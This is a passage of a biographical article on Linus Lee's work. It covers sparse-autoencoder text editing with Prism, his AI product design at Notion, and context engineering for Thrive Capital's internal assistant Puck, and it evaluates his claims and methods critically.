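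Lee expected intervention to be cleaner than addition, but the equations suggest they are almost the same. Suppose the chosen feature has direction d and its activation goes from f to f′. Everything else cancels out, and the new embedding is

x + (f′ − f)d

That is addition with a different strength, if both methods use the same d. So the difference Lee saw between their outputs may have come from the strength he chose or from chance, because the decoder samples words partly at random.

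Lee tested all three editing methods on a description of his own work, which ended with a hope of making people "clearer thinkers and more prolific dreamers". When he used feature gradients to apply a nautical feature, the result ended "better thinkers and more prolific swimmers". He thought this version kept more of the original wording than the other two. After hundreds of edits, he preferred addition for broad changes of topic or style and feature gradients for small changes, such as adding a particular word.

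Many edits changed more than Lee wanted. "This research" sometimes became "her research", and a feature for French produced broken French with a different meaning. Lee said the method could not yet compete with asking a larger model to edit the text. Still, a successful edit is better evidence than a plausible label, because it shows that the feature affects the output rather than just coinciding with certain sentences. However, Lee chose his examples by hand and gave no success rate.

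### Outside tests and later research

Lee lists Prism under *Projects* as a "research prototype", and it remains a demonstration. He released a public demo and code that others could use to check his work, but he did the published evaluation himself. At one count by Ecosyste.ms, the code had three stars and no forks.

In *Bottleneck T5 Text Autoencoder*, the developer Simon Willison drew attention to Lee's notebook and the "fascinating tricks" it made possible. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* provides a small outside test of Contra, comparing it with two other models on a short technical paragraph. SONAR, a much more heavily trained model from Meta, reproduced the paragraph almost word for word, while Contra turned the models' names into "TomatoBox" and "Text4Loaded". One paragraph is weak evidence, and it was the kind of text Lee had warned about, but Contra was clearly not the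 best model available for reproducing text.

In the comments on that review, a reader tried adding and subtracting SONAR embeddings, and the author described the results as "hit or miss (mostly miss)". A model can therefore reproduce text very well without having directions that are easy to edit. Because the reader used simple arithmetic rather than a sparse autoencoder, these results cast more doubt on Lee's 2023 method than on Prism.

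Later research, unrelated to Lee's, supports his caution about labels. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) found that automatic descriptions of features were not robust and worked poorly for features that represent several concepts. They gave such features several descriptions each, which was more accurate in their tests than existing methods. This is encouraging for Lee's approach because it suggests that better labelling can fix part of the problem. But it doesn't show that turning up a well-labelled feature will change only the labelled quality in a text.

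The start-up Guide Labs is more sceptical, arguing in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that it is hard to establish whether methods for explaining a finished model are reliable. It proposes training models to be interpretable from the start, and reports that the internal numbers of models trained this way matched human concepts better as the models grew. Guide Labs is promoting its own alternative, but its criticism applies to Prism, where GPT-4 both wrote the labels and graded them.

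### "Synthesizer for thought"

The day after publishing Prism, Lee described what he wanted to build with it in *Synthesizer for thought* (2024). Once people understood sound as a combination of waves, they could take it apart, change the parts and make sounds that no physical instrument could produce. Lee proposed that writers could do the same with meaning. When he added a feature for parenthood to a sentence about how synthesizers and acoustic instruments produce music, it became "A parent often produces music differently from their children."

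Some of his proposals come directly from music software. A coloured strip beside a story could show how tension or sentiment rises and falls, as a spectrogram shows the frequencies in a song. A writer could adjust tone or technical depth sentence by sentence, like the volume of a track. People could share styles in an online library, as musicians share synthesizer sounds. These were sketches, but Lee had a working heatmap that highlights where a feature appears in a text. He used it to mark dialogue in *Neuromancer* and passages about water in *Moby-Dick*.

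The comparison with sound is imperfect, because splitting a recording into frequencies is an exact calculation that gives the same result whenever the settings are the same. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a particular model and set of texts, and rebuilds the embedding only approximately. Its features also overlap, so turning one up can change others, a problem Lee had invented feature gradients to reduce. Such errors matter less in a heatmap than in an editor, because a misplaced highlight doesn't change the text.

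In July 2024 Lee presented a design for a research tool, described in *A notebook for seeing with language models* (2024). A user writes down a thought, and the notebook finds related documents and lists the concepts they share. The user can combine several concepts into a new one and chart how often it appears over time. While preparing the talk, Lee found an unexpected link in his own data between large creative collaborations and interviews with creative leaders such as film directors. He offered this as an example of a tool surprising its user, but didn't say whether he had checked that the link came from the documents rather than from overlapping features.

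## AI products at Notion and Thrive Capital, 2023 to 2026

Notion makes an app for documents, notes and databases, which many companies use to keep meeting notes and plan projects. Lee joined Notion in January 2023 to learn how an idea gets from a prototype to a large number of people. He had talked to Ivan Zhao, the chief executive, towards the end of his year of research, as he recalled in *Designing Generative AI at Notion with Linus Lee*, an episode of the user research podcast Awkward Silences.

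Lee's decision to join Notion surprised some of his friends, who had expected him to join a lab or start a company. He told Latent Space that the companies that win the market in the first few years of a new technology decide how everyone will use it. Winning companies settled how windows and scrolling work on personal computers, and made home screens and apps the standard on phones. He thought Notion was quick enough to try unusual interfaces and had enough users to make a good one standard.

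In his announcement, Lee listed questions he hoped to work on there. One was how to make writing more like sculpting, so that a writer starts with a rough form and refines it. He called this a "Photoshop for text". Another was how to show people what they can ask for when the only control is a text box.

### Lee's part in Notion AI

By Lee's second-hand account, Zhao and his co-founder Simon Last built the first prototype of Notion AI around October 2022, during a company offsite, after seeing what OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could do. They had founded Notion partly so that people who can't program could make software to suit themselves, and they thought AI would help. Notion announced the product in November, before ChatGPT came out, and Lee joined two months later.

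Cognitive Revolution called Lee an "AI product leader at Notion", while Unsupervised Learning titled its episode *Notion AI Engineer Linus Lee*. Lee called himself a research engineer. He told Awkward Silences that he spent some of his time on how people should interact with AI in Notion, and between a third and a half on more open-ended experiments. He mentioned working on one feature, Autofill, and discussed the team's prompts in detail, but he usually said "we", so it is hard to separate his contribution from his colleagues'.

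### Writer, Autofill and Q&A

The table lists the main features from Lee's first year. The AI block and Autofill appeared no later than the dates shown.

| Feature | Available | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Writer | November 2022, in beta | drafts, rewrites or summarises text on a page |
| AI block | mid-2023 | keeps a summary or other AI text in one part of a page, with a button to refresh it |
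| Autofill | mid-2023 | fills a database column from the contents of each page |
| Q&A | November 2023 | answers questions from the pages in a workspace |

With Autofill, someone who keeps a database of customer interviews can add a "main complaint" column, and the model reads each interview and fills in the cell. If someone later edits an interview, the model can update the cell automatically. Lee compared this to writing a formula in a spreadsheet.

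Writer was, in Lee's words, "a thick layer of prompts" around a language model. Even the prompt for a summary was hard to write, because a page could be a news article, a bug report or almost empty. The team relied on few-shot prompting, giving the model several sample inputs with good outputs before the real input. One sample might pair an almost empty page with a reply that there is nothing to summarise. Lee found it easier to show the model four or five awkward cases than to describe the task completely. Notion's prompts also included examples in each language the company supported.

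To find out what worked, the team interviewed users, studied templates shared by Notion enthusiasts, and counted how often people chose each ready-made prompt. The team learned from these counts that translation was popular outside the United States, though Notion had paid it little attention. The counts measured demand but not the quality of the translations. Lee said that privacy rules barred the team from viewing sensitive information in customers' pages. When he left Notion, he listed evals, or tests that score a model's output, among the topics the team had learned about, but he gave no results.

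Q&A depends on retrieval. When an employee asks, "Can I keep the holiday I didn't use?", for example, the system finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model before it answers. Lee described a common design for such systems in *Compose tasks, not implementations* (2025), though he didn't say that Notion's worked exactly this way.

1. **Query expansion** turns the question into searches that suit the search engine, such as "annual leave carry over" and "unused vacation policy".
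2. **Retrieval** runs the searches and ranks the matching pages. It might find the staff handbook and an announcement from three years ago.
3. **Generation** gives the question and the pages to a language model, which writes the answer.

If a company's AI system finds only an old announcement, it may produce a clear, confident and outdated answer. It also has to enforce permissions so that it doesn't reveal pages an employee isn't allowed to read. Lee said that permissions were one of the biggest changes from his own tools, which he had built mostly for himself.

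### Designing around the prompt

Lee had argued in 2022 that prompts were a poor way to control a model, and Notion's users later gave him stronger evidence. They struggled to describe the result they wanted, and many couldn't think what to ask for. When a host of the Awkward Silences podcast titled a page "Luke and Carol 2023" for notes on a meeting with a colleague, Notion AI filled it with a story about their romance and engagement.

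The team added suggested prompts to help people get started and, before the final release, made it easier to follow up with requests such as "make it shorter". Lee also thought the look of the text box affected what people typed. If it looks like a chat window, people type "hi" and ask odd questions, but if it looks like a search bar, they type keywords. The designer can then tune the model for a narrower range of requests.

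Lee also wanted people to see which text came from AI. AI blocks and Autofill cells have purple borders or icons, so a reader can reasonably assume that a person wrote the rest. These markers work less well when someone asks Writer for a few suggestions and then rewrites them, and he expected the line between human and AI writing to blur.

Lee thought about trust and control together for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. If an agent gets the format of a document wrong, the user can conclude either that they can't trust it or that they lack a good way to tell it what they want. Lee preferred to work on control, because an agent that can do only a few safe things needs less trust. He admitted that someone with a hundred agents couldn't approve every action. He suggested that another AI could summarise the changes for the person to approve in bulk, although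 this would require the person to trust the summary.

These were useful improvements, but people still controlled the model mostly with written instructions. Lee had once proposed letting them drag a handle to make an essay less formal, but none of the features he described in 2023 worked that way. He said some of his earlier prototypes were contributing to Notion's work, but not which ones. A company with millions of customers had good reason to prefer prompts, since his method of editing embeddings often changed more of a text than he intended.

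### Thrive Capital

Lee left Notion in August 2024. In *Joining Thrive Capital* (2024), he wrote that he left to see how the wider world was adapting to AI and to spend much more time on his research into interpretability and interfaces. In early September he joined Thrive, a venture capital firm, as an adviser and entrepreneur in residence. An entrepreneur in residence usually works from an investment firm while developing ideas, often for a new company. Lee's job was to help the founders Thrive had backed use AI, and to continue his own research.

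AI Council's *Linus Lee*, the profile for his May 2026 conference talk, gives him a more senior title, "Head of AI, Thrive Capital", and places him on the firm's product and engineering team. AI Engineer's *Linus Lee*, an undated profile from another conference organiser, also describes him as head of AI. His website biography describes him only as researching and advising on AI at Thrive. The two descriptions are compatible, and Lee may not have updated that sentence. The same page lists a talk from June 2026, so he was probably still at Thrive then.

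Thrive has a large financial interest in AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Thrive Capital's first investor letter shows how completely OpenAI has come to define it*, reports that the firm first invested in OpenAI in 2022, at a valuation of $29 billion. Thrive has since invested about $1 billion more at valuations of $150 billion and $285 billion. By August 2026, one of its funds was worth about $3.7 billion, mostly because of OpenAI and the rocket company SpaceX, though the firm was selling part of its OpenAI stake. This financial interest is relevant to Lee's comments on the value of AI, but he held many of his views before he worked at Thrive.

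### Puck and context engineering

At Thrive, Lee has worked on Puck, the firm's internal assistant. It began as a simple chatbot that retrieved documents and became a general research assistant. The notes to AI Council's 2026 interview *Everyone wants bigger context windows. Linus Lee thinks that's the wrong instinct* put Puck's use at billions of tokens, which measures how much work it has done but not the quality of that work.

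Lee's May 2026 talk was about context engineering, which means choosing what information and tools to give a model while it works on a task. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. According to the summary of the talk, AI Council's *Context Engineering at the Frontier* (2026), early models had such short windows that finding a few good documents made a dramatic difference. Newer models can take in millions of tokens and work for hours, so the problem is now that documents, instructions and the results of earlier steps all compete for the model's attention. A longer window is expensive and only partly solves this.

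Lee treats this as a search problem. In a hypothetical example, an investor asks Puck whether a start-up is keeping its customers. Thrive has 40 documents about the company, averaging 5,000 tokens each, and only 400 of the 200,000 tokens are relevant. If Puck gives the main model every document, 0.2% of what the model reads is relevant. Puck could instead use a subagent, a separate run of a model that does part of the task and reports back. If the subagent reads the documents and returns a 500-token extract with all the relevant passages, 80% of what the main model reads is relevant.

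In this example, the subagent does the same job as a search engine, going through a lot of text and returning a little. Lee argues that indexes, databases, tools and subagents are all ways of finding useful information among noise, so engineers should design them together. This view helpfully suggests testing each part by whether it found what the model needed. But the main model receives only what the subagent returns, so if the subagent misses a sentence about a big customer leaving, the answer will probably be wrong.

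The talk's other subject was combining structured data, such as a table of revenue figures, with unstructured data, such as meeting notes. A database can give the exact latest figure but may not explain it. The notes may explain it, but they are incomplete and often contradict one another. For example, if a start-up's revenue is $12 million in the database and $15 million in a founder's forecast from March, an assistant that treats both as plain text could easily report the wrong one.

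Lee had faced an easier version of this problem with Monocle, his personal search engine, because he knew its data well and could judge the results himself. An investment firm's assistant has to work for people who may not notice when its results leave something out.

### Building systems from tasks

In August 2025, Lee explained how he thought engineers should divide up AI systems. Many software libraries encourage them to treat prompts, tools and models as interchangeable parts. Lee found that this made systems fragile, because when something went wrong he often had to change all three together. For example, a weak prompt might lead to a bad answer, but a better model might have coped with it.

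He proposed instead dividing a system into tasks, each defined as a mapping from inputs to outputs with criteria for judging the outputs. In the question-answering example, query expansion is one task, and its output is good if the searches suit the search engine. An engineer can replace the model that does this task without changing the rest of the system, provided the new model scores as well as the old one.

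This depends on having good criteria for each task, which can be hard to define. For example, a new query expander might find more relevant pages but also many more irrelevant ones. An engineer who measured only the relevant pages found would see an improvement, even though the final answers could get worse. Lee wrote that when the only reliable test is the final answer, it may be better to treat the whole process as one task and train the system on the result.

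He also expected engineers to redraw the boundaries as models improve, citing the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods built on human expertise. By the same reasoning, models may take over some of the searching and filtering that Lee designed for Puck. His advice to define tasks by their results would still help engineers tell when a simpler system had become good enough.

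Lee also applied the idea to teams. When software takes over a task, companies often just have the person who used to do it check the output. He thought they could gain more by rethinking the work, for example by doing a monthly job continuously or replacing similar steps in several departments with one shared program.

### Engaged interfaces and human agency

In his last month at Notion, Lee published *Instrumental interfaces, engaged interfaces* (2024), which distinguishes two ways of using a tool. In instrumental use, a person only wants the result, while in engaged use, they get something from the process. Lee's test is whether the user would press a magic button that instantly finished the task exactly as they wanted. Someone ordering dinner would press it, but someone playing the piano would not.

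The same tool can serve both kinds of use. When Lee moved to New York, he followed turn-by-turn directions to arrive on time, but he also studied the subway map and eventually memorized most of Manhattan's routes. Following the directions didn't require him to learn anything. People often work out what they think while they write, and automating writing could let them skip that thinking, which is a good reason to be careful about it.

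Lee had once felt what he called a moral aversion to instrumental tools, but by 2024 he thought both kinds were worth making. He believed most AI interfaces aimed at faster and cheaper work because that goal was easy to define, and that designers had yet to discover the best ways to explore and understand things with AI. He also claimed that Notion and the messaging app Slack had succeeded because they were beautiful and fun, not just because they made workers more efficient. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence and was working for Notion at the time.

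Much of Lee's work at Thrive is probably instrumental by his own test, since an investor who asks Puck for a fact would usually be glad to press the magic button. But he continued to argue for other uses of AI. In *Wonder engines* (2025), he wrote that productivity means doing existing things more efficiently, while the most interesting advances come from discovering new things to do. He complained that economic forecasts can measure AI's effects only on the world as people now understand it. This criticism is fair, though wonder is even harder to measure, and Lee thought nobody could optimise for it.

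In an undated note on his micro-blog, Lee described a "humanist view of AI", in which people go on working, creating and debating with better tools. He wanted AI to extend people's ability to choose and pursue their own aims, and approved of a friend's remark that AI should "gesture, not instruct". He made a similar point in *Radio City* (2025), where he admired a sculpture at New York's Rockefeller Plaza of people using a telephone, a typewriter and a camera, because the people are the subject and the machines are their tools. Dialectic's August 2025 interview with him, *Engineering for Aliveness*, begins with how technology can concentrate or distribute power.

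Lee has said little publicly about AI risk or regulation. He argued in 2022 that interface design is part of alignment, but none of the titles in his list of *Posts* mentions AI risk, alignment or regulation. *Linus aka @thesephist* (Tanglao, 2021) quotes a passage about hardware from his essay "The long future of artificial intelligence". In it, he compared starting up a server farm to train GPT-3 with starting up a building-sized computer in the early days of computing. He imagined that if people have a much later model in their pockets in a hundred years, it will run on an entirely new material.

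In June 2026 Lee gave a talk called "Notational Intelligence" at the Cursor Compile event, reusing the title of an essay from January 2022. He had told Latent Space that the essay was about how notations help people think. Chemical and mathematical symbols, for instance, make complicated ideas easier to work with than ordinary sentences do. When he joined Notion, he asked whether language models could help create a better notation for ideas in general, and compared the possible improvement to the change from Roman to Indo-Arabic numerals.

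Lee hoped for a notation that would help people work with ideas as Arabic numerals help them with arithmetic. To multiply 23 by 14, a person can add 23 × 10 and 23 × 4, or 230 and 92, to get 322. This is easier than multiplying XXIII by XIV because each digit's position shows whether it counts tens or ones. But arithmetic has exact rules, and a notation for ideas would have to represent words such as "formal" or "hopeful", whose meaning depends on the reader and the context.
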